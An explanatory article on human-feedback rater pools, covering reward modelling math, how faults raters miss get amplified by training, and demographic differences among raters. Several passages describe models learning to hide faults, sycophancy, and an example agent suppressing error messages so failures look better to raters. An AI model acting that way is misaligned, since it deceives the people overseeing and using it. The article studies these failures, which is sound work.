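# Rater pools and their blind spots in human feedback data

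## How human ratings train a language model, and what a blind spot is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of its answers are better. A model that has only learned to predict the next word in a large body of text writes fluently, but it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, and it reproduces falsehoods and abuse from the text. No one can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer, and RLHF turns a large number of these choices into a score that a computer can maximize. The people who make the choices are raters; companies also call them annotators or labelers. In the best-documented cases, a few dozen people did most of this work for models meant to serve a far larger public, so anything they tended to overlook could end up in the answers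 that everyone else gets.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave their raters at the AI company Anthropic a worked example. A user with a cat has just got a dog and asks how to introduce them. One answer recommends a slow, controlled introduction and a separate safe space for each animal. The other gives bad advice and an invented statistic. It claims that 70% of owners with several pets have this trouble and that veterinarians have a technique that always works, feeding the animals right next to each other at every meal.

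A rater sees two such answers and picks one. The record of that choice, called a preference comparison, contains the prompt, both answers, and which one the rater picked, but not the reason. The record is the same whether the rater picked the feeding technique because it sounded authoritative or because they checked the advice and found it to be good.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the whole procedure for training InstructGPT, a forerunner of OpenAI's ChatGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers that raters had written to about 13,000 prompts. Raters then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 preference comparisons, one for each pair of answers. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model,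 which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number, the reward, for any prompt and answer.

The fitting rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. If the rewards are equal, each answer has an even chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the gaps between rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes none of them.

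This formula is convenient, but it makes strong assumptions about raters. It gives each answer one reward, whoever is judging. It has no term for the rater, so a veterinarian's choice counts the same as a guess. It also treats disagreement between raters as random variation, of the kind expected when two answers are close in quality. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A because it reads well and 40% prefer B because they know the subject. The best-fitting reward model gives A a reward about 0.4 higher than B's, and nothing in the fit shows that the minority chose B because they knew the subject.

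Raters have no part in the last stage. The language model in training, now called the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 such rounds. A policy that chases the reward too far tends to find answers that score well for reasons no person would endorse, so the researchers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Leaving aside an extra term that preserves general language ability, the policy maximizes

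r(answer) − β × log(P_policy(answer) / P_start(answer))

with β set at 0.02 for InstructGPT. The penalty is large for an answer that has become much more probable than it was under the starting model. For an answer that the starting model would have written anyway, it is close to zero.

Many later developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. In its standard form, this method relies on the same formula and the same assumptions about raters.

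### The rater pool and its blind spots

A rater pool is all the people whose judgments enter a feedback dataset, together with how the company recruited, instructed and paid them. Three properties of a pool affect what its raters notice. Demographic background, such as age, nationality or first language, influences what people find offensive or slanted and which customs they understand. Raters also need expertise to see that a drug dose or a line of code is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip tasks they lacked the knowledge to judge, though some raters used a translation service to evaluate simple instructions in languages they did not speak. The third property is the habits raters form on the work platform, especially speed. Bai and colleagues remarked that paying per task encouraged quicker conversations.

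A blind spot is a kind of error or manipulation that a rater pool notices too rarely for its ratings to penalize it. A fault's detection share is the fraction of judgments in which the rater notices it. Both depend on the fault as well as the pool, since the same people may catch nearly every insult but almost no wrong dosages.

Blind spots can also arise when raters could check a claim but don't. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying isn't helpful, and their longer instructions warned that the model would often fabricate websites and that raters should be very suspicious of any link. Raters still often preferred answers with broken links, which they could have caught with one click and which the researchers considered "probably one of the simplest possible 'lies' to debunk". The researchers had not expected raters to do much fact-checking, and the warning evidently did not get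 them to do it.

The same project provides a second, weaker example. The reward model scored a confident answer about US presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance, even though the confident answer gave the wrong number of electors and the wrong number needed to win. But people had written both answers by hand as a test, and the reward model had trained only on text from language models. It may have misjudged the answers because this kind of text was unfamiliar, rather than because it had learned a weakness of its raters.

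### Three causes of an odd label

When a rater prefers the answer that a researcher considers worse, the rater may have different values, such as a preference for bluntness over tact. The rater may also have missed a fault, or had no real opinion and picked an answer only because the task required one.

Survey researchers have long known about the last of these. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF data often has the same defect, particularly where judgments depend on values. In experiments on two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences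 when one answer is clearly better.

Asking raters the same question again later helps identify those without an opinion, because their answers vary. It does not distinguish raters with different values from raters who missed a fault. A rater who prefers bluntness will still prefer it next month, and a rater who could not see that the feeding advice was wrong will probably still miss the error. Telling raters about the fault does distinguish them, because only those who missed it have a reason to change their answer. Missed faults are therefore hard to find in existing data. Consistency checks do not detect them, and agreement checks do not either if everyone in the pool misses the same fault.

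Whether a choice is a mistake depends on the rater's role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, raters who provide evidence about matters of fact or opinion, and raters who have authority as representatives of the public. A rater who accepts a false statement about electors has made a mistake in either of the first two roles. But a rater who represents the public on how frank a chatbot should be can't be mistaken in that way, and disagreement on that question is part of what the designers ought to find out. The idea of a blind spot therefore applies mainly to questions whose answers don't depend on the rater's taste. Coyne finds all three roles in the RLHF literature, where researchers generally don't explicitly defend them or even distinguish between them.

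### What it means to "learn to hide" a fault

Training on human ratings can leave a language model with mostly hidden faults, even if the model has no plan to hide them. For example, a model might give bad pet advice in ten answers out of a hundred. Five of the bad answers contradict themselves, and five read smoothly and cite a made-up statistic. Raters reject the contradictory answers but accept the smooth ones. The reward model learns this pattern, so training makes the contradictory answers rare while the smooth ones remain. Bad advice is now less common, but almost all of what remains is the kind that raters miss. If raters like the statistic, training can make the smooth bad answers more common than they were at the start.

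The penalty for drifting from the starting model offers little protection here, because a pretrained model already writes plausible invented statistics and the policy does not have to move far to produce more of them.

Training selects against the errors that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss, much as a pesticide leaves behind the insects it fails to kill. This can happen even if the policy doesn't represent its raters or aim to deceive them. A sufficiently capable model might also predict what its raters will overlook and exploit it deliberately, but that stronger claim needs its own evidence.

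Ouyang and colleagues suspected that raters had introduced a milder fault, excessive hedging, into their model. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers had told raters to reward humility about uncertain matters. They thought that raters had probably come to favor hedging for its own sake and that the reward model had learned this preference, but they did not test this explanation.

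### The pools that two companies described in 2022

The fullest accounts of rater pools come from the two projects already mentioned.

| | InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (Bai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 40 contractors | About 30 regular workers and a larger occasional group; roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data |
| Source | Upwork and Scale AI | Amazon Mechanical Turk (US workers with its "Master" qualification) and Upwork |
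| Screening | Agreement with researchers on sensitive content and on rankings; skill in answering sensitive prompts; self-reported ability to recognize sensitive speech about various groups | Spot checks of the quality and variety of their writing; no filter on the quality of their ratings |
| Agreement | About 73% with one another | About 63% with Anthropic's researchers |
| Survey | 19 replies: 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American; about three quarters under 35; 89% with a degree | 28 regular workers: 68% white; 89% under 45; 71% with a degree |

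Pools can differ a lot even within one company. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, hired and trained its raters directly, and the 21 who answered a survey were more likely to be white and American.

Neither company reported a screening test specifically for spotting factual errors. OpenAI screened mainly for sensitivity to offensive material, and Anthropic mainly for good writing, hoping that people who wrote well would also judge well. OpenAI also told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness while they were producing training data, so an error could go unpenalized even when a rater noticed it. Most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor, with no second opinion.

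Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their results depended on which raters they had hired. Raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. Reward models trained on data from four fifths of the raters predicted the remaining fifth's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the raters in the training data. These results are decent evidence that the model had not merely fitted individual raters' quirks, but much weaker evidence about blind spots, since the new raters came from the same vendors and may well have missed the same things.

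### What companies disclose now, and what raters still do

Companies have disclosed less since then. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. He found most of the detail in papers from 2022 and 2023. From GPT-4 onward, OpenAI published nothing further about who its raters were. Meta described tests of reading, writing and judgment for the people who wrote example answers for Llama 2, but gave no headcount or demographics for the project, which collected about 1.4 million comparisons. Google said it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but did not make clear whether these include preference data. Chalkidis found no information on hiring or preparation for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

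Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its models, still include a passage on raters. ConductAtlas, a website that compares platforms' policies, reproduces the clause from the 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8. The clause, as reproduced there, lists three jobs for workers: preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behavior. The rest covers fair pay and safe workplaces. It includes no number of workers, screening method or demographic breakdown. Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each have a section on crowd workers that takes up less than a page.

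In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes practice as of 2026, Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Programs can check many answers in mathematics and code, and whether a response follows instructions such as starting every sentence with the letter g, so those comparisons need no rater. AI judges now make some of the other comparisons. According to Chalkidis, Meta and Alibaba had reported by early 2025 that most of their training data came from models.

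Developers still use human judgment for questions no program can settle, such as whether an answer is helpful, well pitched or safe. Lambert reports that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular models, usually through vendors who deliver in weekly batches, and that a typical contract might run for six weeks. People also write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do, and chatbot users contribute when they click thumbs-up or choose between two replies. Lambert notes that no open model comes with its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Outsiders who want to know what a rater pool misses have to rely on the early datasets, on public collections such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer, or on raters they recruit themselves.

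## Formal models of how missed errors become rewarded

Suppose that a chatbot can answer a medical question in two ways. One reply is plain and correct. The other sounds more assured but contains an error. Raters who notice the error still choose the flawed reply 10% of the time, perhaps because it is better organized, while raters who miss it choose it 70% of the time. If d is the detection share, the flawed reply wins a comparison with probability

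P = 0.1 × d + 0.7 × (1 − d) = 0.7 − 0.6d

P is above one half whenever d is below one third, so the flawed reply earns the higher reward even if raters catch the error in 30% of judgments.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the flawed reply's reward exceeds the correct one's by ln(P / (1 − P)). At d = 0.1, P is 0.64 and the gap is 0.58. The gap's effect on the policy depends on the optimization strength, which is one divided by the penalty β for drifting from the starting model. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(strength × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. At a strength of 5, a gap of 0.58 multiplies the odds of the flawed reply by about 18. If the starting model gave that reply 10% of the time, the trained policy gives it about 66% of the time.

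| Detection share | Flawed reply wins | Reward gap | Flawed replies after training, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | +0.85 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 64% | +0.58 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 58% | +0.32 | 36% |
| One third | 50% | 0 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 46% | −0.16 | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 40% | −0.41 | 1.4% |

A missed error is rewarded only if the raters who miss it tend to prefer the flawed reply. Suppose raters who miss the error choose the flawed reply with probability b, and raters who notice it do so with probability a. The two replies then break even when the share of judgments that catch the error is (b − 0.5) / (b − a). When b is 0.5, this threshold is zero, so any detection means the flawed reply is chosen less than half the time. When b is 0.9 and a is still 0.1, the threshold rises to half of all judgments. Training therefore favors errors that come with something raters like, such as the invented statistic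 in the pet advice.

The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that fits them exactly, and training that reaches its optimum. InstructGPT's penalty of 0.02 corresponds to a strength of 50, at which the optimal policy would give the flawed reply practically every time, but real training only approximates that policy. The calculation also assumes that the reward model can distinguish the two replies. A model that detects an assured tone but not the error will reward assurance in correct answers too, and the error will spread only if assured answers contain it more often. The calculation holds d fixed, too, although errors that survive early training are probably harder to spot.

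With one rater per comparison, a pool where one rater in ten always catches the error produces the same data as a pool where every rater catches it one time in ten.

### How optimization amplifies a fault

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Their subject is sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed or implied, but the mathematics applies to any trait of an answer. Let g be a number that measures the trait, r the reward and k the optimization strength. Their Theorem 1 is

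average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^(k × r)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(k × r), and both Z and the covariance refer to answers from the starting model. Training makes a trait more common exactly when answers with more of it tend to have a higher exponentiated reward.

For a fault that an answer either has or lacks, the change becomes

p × (1 − p) × (M1 − M0) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that have the fault, and M1 and M0 are the averages of e^(k × r) among answers with and without it. In the medical example at d = 0.1, setting the correct reply's reward to zero makes M0 equal to 1, M1 about 17.8 and Z about 2.68. The share of answers with the fault then rises by 0.56, from 10% to 66%.

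The factor p × (1 − p) matters because training has little to amplify if the starting model almost never makes the error. With the same reward gap, an error that appears in one answer in a thousand rises to only 1.7% of answers. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification nearly disappears where the starting model is confident of the right answer regardless of what the user believes. The risk is greatest on questions where the model is already uncertain.

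The exponential gives great weight to the highest-scoring answers, so comparing average rewards can be misleading. Suppose every correct answer has a reward of 1, and 99 out of 100 flawed answers have a reward of 0. The remaining flawed answer is so well disguised that its reward is 3. Flawed answers still score far worse on average. If they start at 10% of all answers, training at a strength of 1 cuts them to below 5%, but training at a strength of 5 raises them to 96%, nearly all of them the well-disguised kind. Theorem 2 of the same paper shows that the comparison of average rewards determines whether flawed answers become more or less common only when optimization is weak.

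Some developers skip further training and use the reward model to choose the highest-reward answer from N answers drawn from the starting model, a method called best-of-N. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar covariance formula for this method, but here only the ranking of the rewards matters, not the size of the gaps between them. In the medical example, the flawed reply gets the highest reward if the detection share is below one third, so the system returns it whenever it appears among the N draws. With ten draws, that happens 65% of the time, whether the reward gap is 0.58 or 0.01.

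### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Theorem 1 takes the reward as given. To trace the reward back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which exactly one answer has the fault. Only these comparisons can shift the reward of faulty answers relative to sound ones. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), over mixed pairs of the starting model's answers, where P is the probability that raters choose the faulty answer. Theorem 4 states that if the Bradley-Terry formula can represent the raters' preferences exactly, faulty answers have a higher average reward than sound ones if and only if this statistic is positive. The proof shows that the statistic equals the average reward gap.

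Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting wins. Suppose the flawed answer comes in ten equally common versions. Nine of them each beat the correct answer 60% of the time, for log-odds of +0.41. The tenth makes an absurd claim and wins only 1% of the time, for log-odds of −4.60. Flawed answers win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so their average reward is lower than the correct answer's. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any overall win rate below 100% if the rare losses are lopsided enough.

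A rater with strong convictions does not outweigh many indifferent ones. A toxicologist who is certain that a dose would kill may choose more consistently than other raters, but still records one choice per comparison. An answer gets log-odds of −4.60 only when 99 out of 100 judgments go against it. If its flaw is a factual error, nearly every rater must notice the error, so a knowledgeable minority can't produce that result.

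The negative average also gives little protection. In the example with ten versions, it predicts the direction of change only for strengths below about 0.1. At a strength of 5, training nearly eliminates the absurd version, but the nine plausible ones become more common, and flawed answers rise from 10% to 43% of the total.

Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the bias statistic is +0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. Their Theorem 5 limits how far the reward gap can fall below the bias statistic. If all the choice probabilities, real and fitted, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are off by ε on average, the reward gap is at least the bias statistic minus ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With probabilities between 10% and 90% and an average error of two percentage points, the deduction is 0.22, so a bias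 of 0.58 would guarantee a positive gap. With probabilities as extreme as 1% and 99%, the deduction is about 2, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

A proof that bias in raters' choices carries over to the reward doesn't establish that raters have that bias. Shapira and colleagues found a bias toward agreement in public reward models on roughly 30–40% of the prompts they tried. They conjecture that it is stronger when users rate answers to their own prompts.

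### A correction that needs a detector

The same analysis yields a remedy. Shapira and colleagues consider all policies that show the fault no more often than the starting model does, and look for the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result. Theorem 6 shows that there is exactly one, and that developers can obtain it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every faulty answer:

penalty = max(0, ln(M1 / M0) / k)

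In the medical example, this equals 0.58, the size of the reward gap. The flawed share returns to its starting value of 10% and goes no lower. A separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts, which keeps the fault from growing on average.

To apply the penalty, developers need a program that detects the fault during training. For sycophancy, it must detect that the answer agrees with the user and that the user is wrong. For a hidden factual error, it would have to find what the raters missed, and a developer with such a program could use it to check the answers directly. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that any practical detector will be noisy and that training against it may exploit its mistakes. They did not test the correction, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a score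 for agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

### Averaging over raters who noticed and raters who did not

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the effects of hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model. Hidden context can include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, or a momentary lapse. Whether a rater noticed an error is also hidden context.

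The reward model provably handles hidden context in the same way as a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters choose it over the other answers. With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the learned rewards rank answers exactly by Borda count. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that as the penalty for drifting from the reference policy weakens, all of the policy's probability moves to the answer with the highest count.

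Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users find the information slightly annoying and lose 1 unit of utility each, while the other 20% gain 20 units each. Including the information benefits users by 3.2 units on average, but responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so training removes it.

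The penalty for an error that only experts can see depends on the share of raters who notice it and reject the answer for it, because a choice between two answers doesn't record how bad the error is. A dosing mistake that could kill receives the same penalty as a misspelled drug name if the same share of raters rejects an answer for each. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They don't consider ranking by average benefit always preferable, since it would give the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences.

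With more than two answers, one containing an error can win even if most raters notice the error. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes five people ranking three colors. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Three of the five prefer blue to red, but across all five rankings red wins seven pairwise comparisons and blue wins six, so red has the highest Borda count. Suppose red is a confident answer with an error, blue is a blunt correct answer, and green is a friendly but vague one. Three raters notice the error and rank the correct answer first, yet the flawed answer gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to the vague one. The one-third threshold in the medical example therefore holds only when the two replies are the only candidates.

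The three raters could prevent this by ranking the flawed answer last, below the vague one they like less. The correct answer would then come first with six pairings won, against five for the vague answer and four for the flawed one. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count generally gives raters this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* assumes that each rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so people choose more consistently when they care more. Under this assumption, the best achievable average benefit is at most about 1.2 times that of the Borda winner if raters choose fairly randomly, and at most about 6.4 times if they are five times as sensitive to differences in quality. But these bounds concern benefit as the raters perceive it, so a policy can satisfy them perfectly and still give bad advice if they missed an error.

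Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range signals that something the data doesn't record is dividing the raters. They tested the model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which raters had judged some comparisons by one standard and some by the other. The answers explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. When the researchers used the pessimistic end of each range as the score, the model rated the harmful answer higher on 13% of prompts designed to trick chatbots, against 25% for an ordinary reward model. Like an agreement check, this method can reveal an error that divides the raters but not one that they all miss.

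### Raters who see only part of what happened

In the examples so far, raters saw the whole answer. When a model runs commands or reads websites before replying, much of its work is hidden from them. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a rater who sees only part of the trace, forms a belief about what happened, and chooses according to the value implied by that belief. They prove that standard RLHF then maximizes how good the behavior looks to raters rather than how good it is.

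In one example, an agent installs graphics software and can suppress error messages. If it suppresses them and the installation fails, the log is empty. Suppose raters value a visible failure at −5. When they see an empty log, they think there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, which they value at 0. They therefore value the empty log at −1, so hiding the failure looks 4 points better than showing it. This advantage disappears if raters are suspicious enough of empty logs. In simulations, the agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

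Lang and colleagues define two ways in which such training can go wrong, both relative to the policy that is actually best:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that raters overestimate the results by more on average, and that the policy looks better to them.
- **Overjustification** means that raters underestimate the results by less on average, but that the actual results are worse.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. In their software example, an agent produces long logs because raters don't trust a silent success, even though they dislike reading the logs.

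Lang and colleagues' main theorem applies when the same events always produce the same trace. If RLHF produces a policy that looks best to raters but isn't, and the policy that is actually best doesn't look best to them, then the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but the researchers consider that unrealistic.

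Knowing what raters believe would help, but not always enough. When Lang and colleagues gave their learning algorithm the exact beliefs of simulated raters, it found the best policy in three of four test cases, and they attributed one of those successes to luck. The algorithm fell short because raters see the same success message whether or not the agent would have suppressed an error, so it can't infer from their choices how much they object to suppression.

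A chatbot user may read a wrong answer in full but lack the knowledge to judge it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the theory to this case. They describe an answer by its features, such as clarity and correctness. To get the answer's true value, they multiply each feature's actual strength by how much the rater cares about that feature, then add the results. The rating is calculated the same way, but with the strengths the rater believes the features have. A rater who values correct proofs highly may therefore still give a high rating to an incorrect one that they believe is correct.

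If developers knew what raters believe about the answers they see, they could reinterpret the ratings. Lang and Forré discuss an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand hovered between a ball and the camera, and evaluators sometimes thought it had grasped the ball. Developers who knew of this mistake could take the approval as evidence that people want the ball grasped, and reward actual grasping. But if a pool of raters believes every answer it sees is correct, correctness adds the same amount to every rating and cancels out of every comparison, so developers could not learn from even unlimited data whether these raters care about it. Lang and Forré suggest using AI models to approximate what people believe about an answer, but they have not yet tested this idea.

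### Which slips cancel and which add up

Large datasets average out some rating mistakes. Suppose that raters press the wrong button 20% of the time, whichever answer they prefer. A flawed answer that should win 30% of comparisons will then win 38%. It still loses most of them, and more data makes that clearer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that if the random error in raters' judgments is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, then, under mild conditions, the learned rewards still rank answers by their average value.

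A missed fault is a different kind of mistake because it can only help the flawed answer. Even when raters miss it independently, their mistakes push in the same direction. In the medical example at d = 0.1, going from a hundred comparisons to ten thousand only gives a more precise estimate of the flawed reply's 64% win rate. Ghafouri and colleagues found something similar in two existing RLHF datasets, where raters' inconsistency leaned in a particular direction rather than being random.

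Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, separate the direction of raters' mistakes from the correlation between them. Their hypothesis is that long exposure to distressing material, under pressure and with little support, shifts what raters reward. They expect strained raters to favor answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If a fraction f of judgments comes from raters in this state, and the state changes the probability of choosing a given answer by δ, then

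overall choice probability = original probability + f × δ

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, which gives a reward gap of 0.12. This gap is small, but at a strength of 5 it would increase a trait's frequency from 10% of answers to about 17%. The shift is the same whether or not the raters' states are correlated.

Correlation between raters reduces how much evidence the data contain. Raters who work for one vendor, on one schedule and with similar material may do better or worse on the same days. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the equivalent number of independent raters by dividing the actual number by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9 and the result is about 48. The standard error of an even split grows from 1.6 percentage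 points to about 7, so an analyst could easily miss a shift of 3 points or see one where there is none.

These parameters are illustrative, and no one has measured the correlation among RLHF raters. For AI judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Using judges from different model families or with different prompts did not remove the shared errors. Human raters differ from one another in other ways, so the figure does not carry over to them, but it shows that ten agreeing verdicts can be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

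The rater-state hypothesis is untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk base its plausibility mainly on reports about content moderators and safety labelers, and acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with cumulative exposure, which only companies with records on individual raters could check. If raters' choices stayed stable over time, after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis. Their proposed pilot study would test whether public models' answers show the expected style, but it could not show that strained raters had caused it.

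The same arithmetic would apply to fatigue. Suppose rested raters catch the medical error in 40% of judgments and tired raters catch it in 20%. If tired raters make half of the judgments, the overall detection share is 30%, just below the threshold. The pool then rewards an error that it would have penalized if all its raters had been rested.

### The numbers that theory cannot supply

All of these models take the raters' behavior as an input. To apply the medical example to a real pool, a developer would need to know what share of raters notice that kind of error, and how likely raters who notice it and raters who don't are to choose the flawed answer. Preference comparisons don't contain these numbers. A 58% win rate for flawed answers could come from a pool that catches the error 20% of the time and otherwise moderately favors the flawed answer, or from one that catches it 40% of the time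 and otherwise strongly favors it.

Researchers can estimate the numbers by planting known errors and asking raters what they noticed, but near the threshold they need a lot of data. If raters catch 33 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection share runs from about 24% to 43%. With the choice probabilities and strength of the medical example, the flawed share after training could be anywhere from about 25% down to 3.5%. The estimate would also hold only for that kind of error, in those subjects and working conditions, and it would go out of date as training changed the policy's errors.

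## Datasets in which different groups rate the same answers

Suppose nurses flag 30% of a chatbot's answers as unsafe and students flag 20%. If the two groups saw different answers, the nurses may be stricter, or they may have been given worse answers. If both groups judged the same answers, worse answers can't explain the difference. Ordinary preference data rarely allow this comparison, because a single rater usually judges each pair of answers. A few research datasets do allow it, because they have several raters per item (an answer, conversation or comparison) and record some information about the raters.

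The number of people in each group matters as much as the number of ratings. Ten nurses who each judge 1,000 answers produce 10,000 ratings, but two unusually strict nurses among the ten can still make nurses in general look strict.

### Safety judgments by race, age and gender

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety ratings for 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unacceptable reply. All 123 raters, who were based in the US, judged every conversation by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, political positions and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's label for the conversation was "unsafe". The researchers then removed 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. About 60% of the remaining ratings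 were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, used these ratings to test whether raters from the same group agreed more with one another than with outsiders. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Alpha corrects for chance because raters who mostly answer "safe" will often agree by luck. Within each age, gender and racial group, alpha was between 0.145 and 0.215. With the mix of labels in DICES, an alpha of 0.17 means that two random raters give the same label about 56% of the time, compared with 47% by chance. Individual raters therefore disagree a great deal even within the same group, in addition to any differences between groups.

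Prabhakaran and colleagues divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 suggests that members share a view that outsiders don't. To check whether chance could explain a ratio, they shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times and counted how often the random groups had a ratio at least as extreme as the real group's.

Age and gender made no significant difference on their own, but race did, with a ratio of 1.14 for Latine raters. Effects were larger for combinations of race and gender. White men had a ratio of 1.26 and called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, compared with about twice as often in the whole pool. Asian women had a ratio of 0.54, meaning they agreed with raters outside their group more than with one another. White women also had a ratio below 1, so treating White raters as a single group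 hid opposite patterns among men and women.

These findings are only suggestive. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested many groups on several measures, and some tests will look significant by chance. After a correction for this, only two DICES results in their main table remain significant: the ratio for White men and Latine women's agreement with outsiders. The first is based on more than 3,000 ratings, but only nine men supplied them. But the researchers point out that many more results passed the uncorrected test than chance would predict.

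They also applied the method to a dataset in which 4,309 people from 21 countries had rated the offensiveness of social media comments. In that dataset, region and age each had a significant effect on their own. A developer therefore can't assume that the characteristics that mattered for one task will be the ones that matter for another.

Earlier studies of text labeling had found group differences. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) gave four tasks to 1,484 people, in samples that matched the US population by sex, age and race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains no chatbot answers. In one task, participants rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Black raters scored the same comment about 0.29 points higher than White raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored it about 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Men and women did not differ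 significantly.

Another POPQUORN task is more relevant to blind spots because it had right and wrong answers. Participants read a passage and highlighted the words that answered a question. Pei and Jurgens scored the highlights from 0 to 1 by their overlap with a reference answer. People with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those with only a high school education. Differences by age and race were larger, and Pei and Jurgens note that the racial differences mirror known disparities in education and economic opportunity. A rater's background can affect how accurately they read, as well as what they find offensive.

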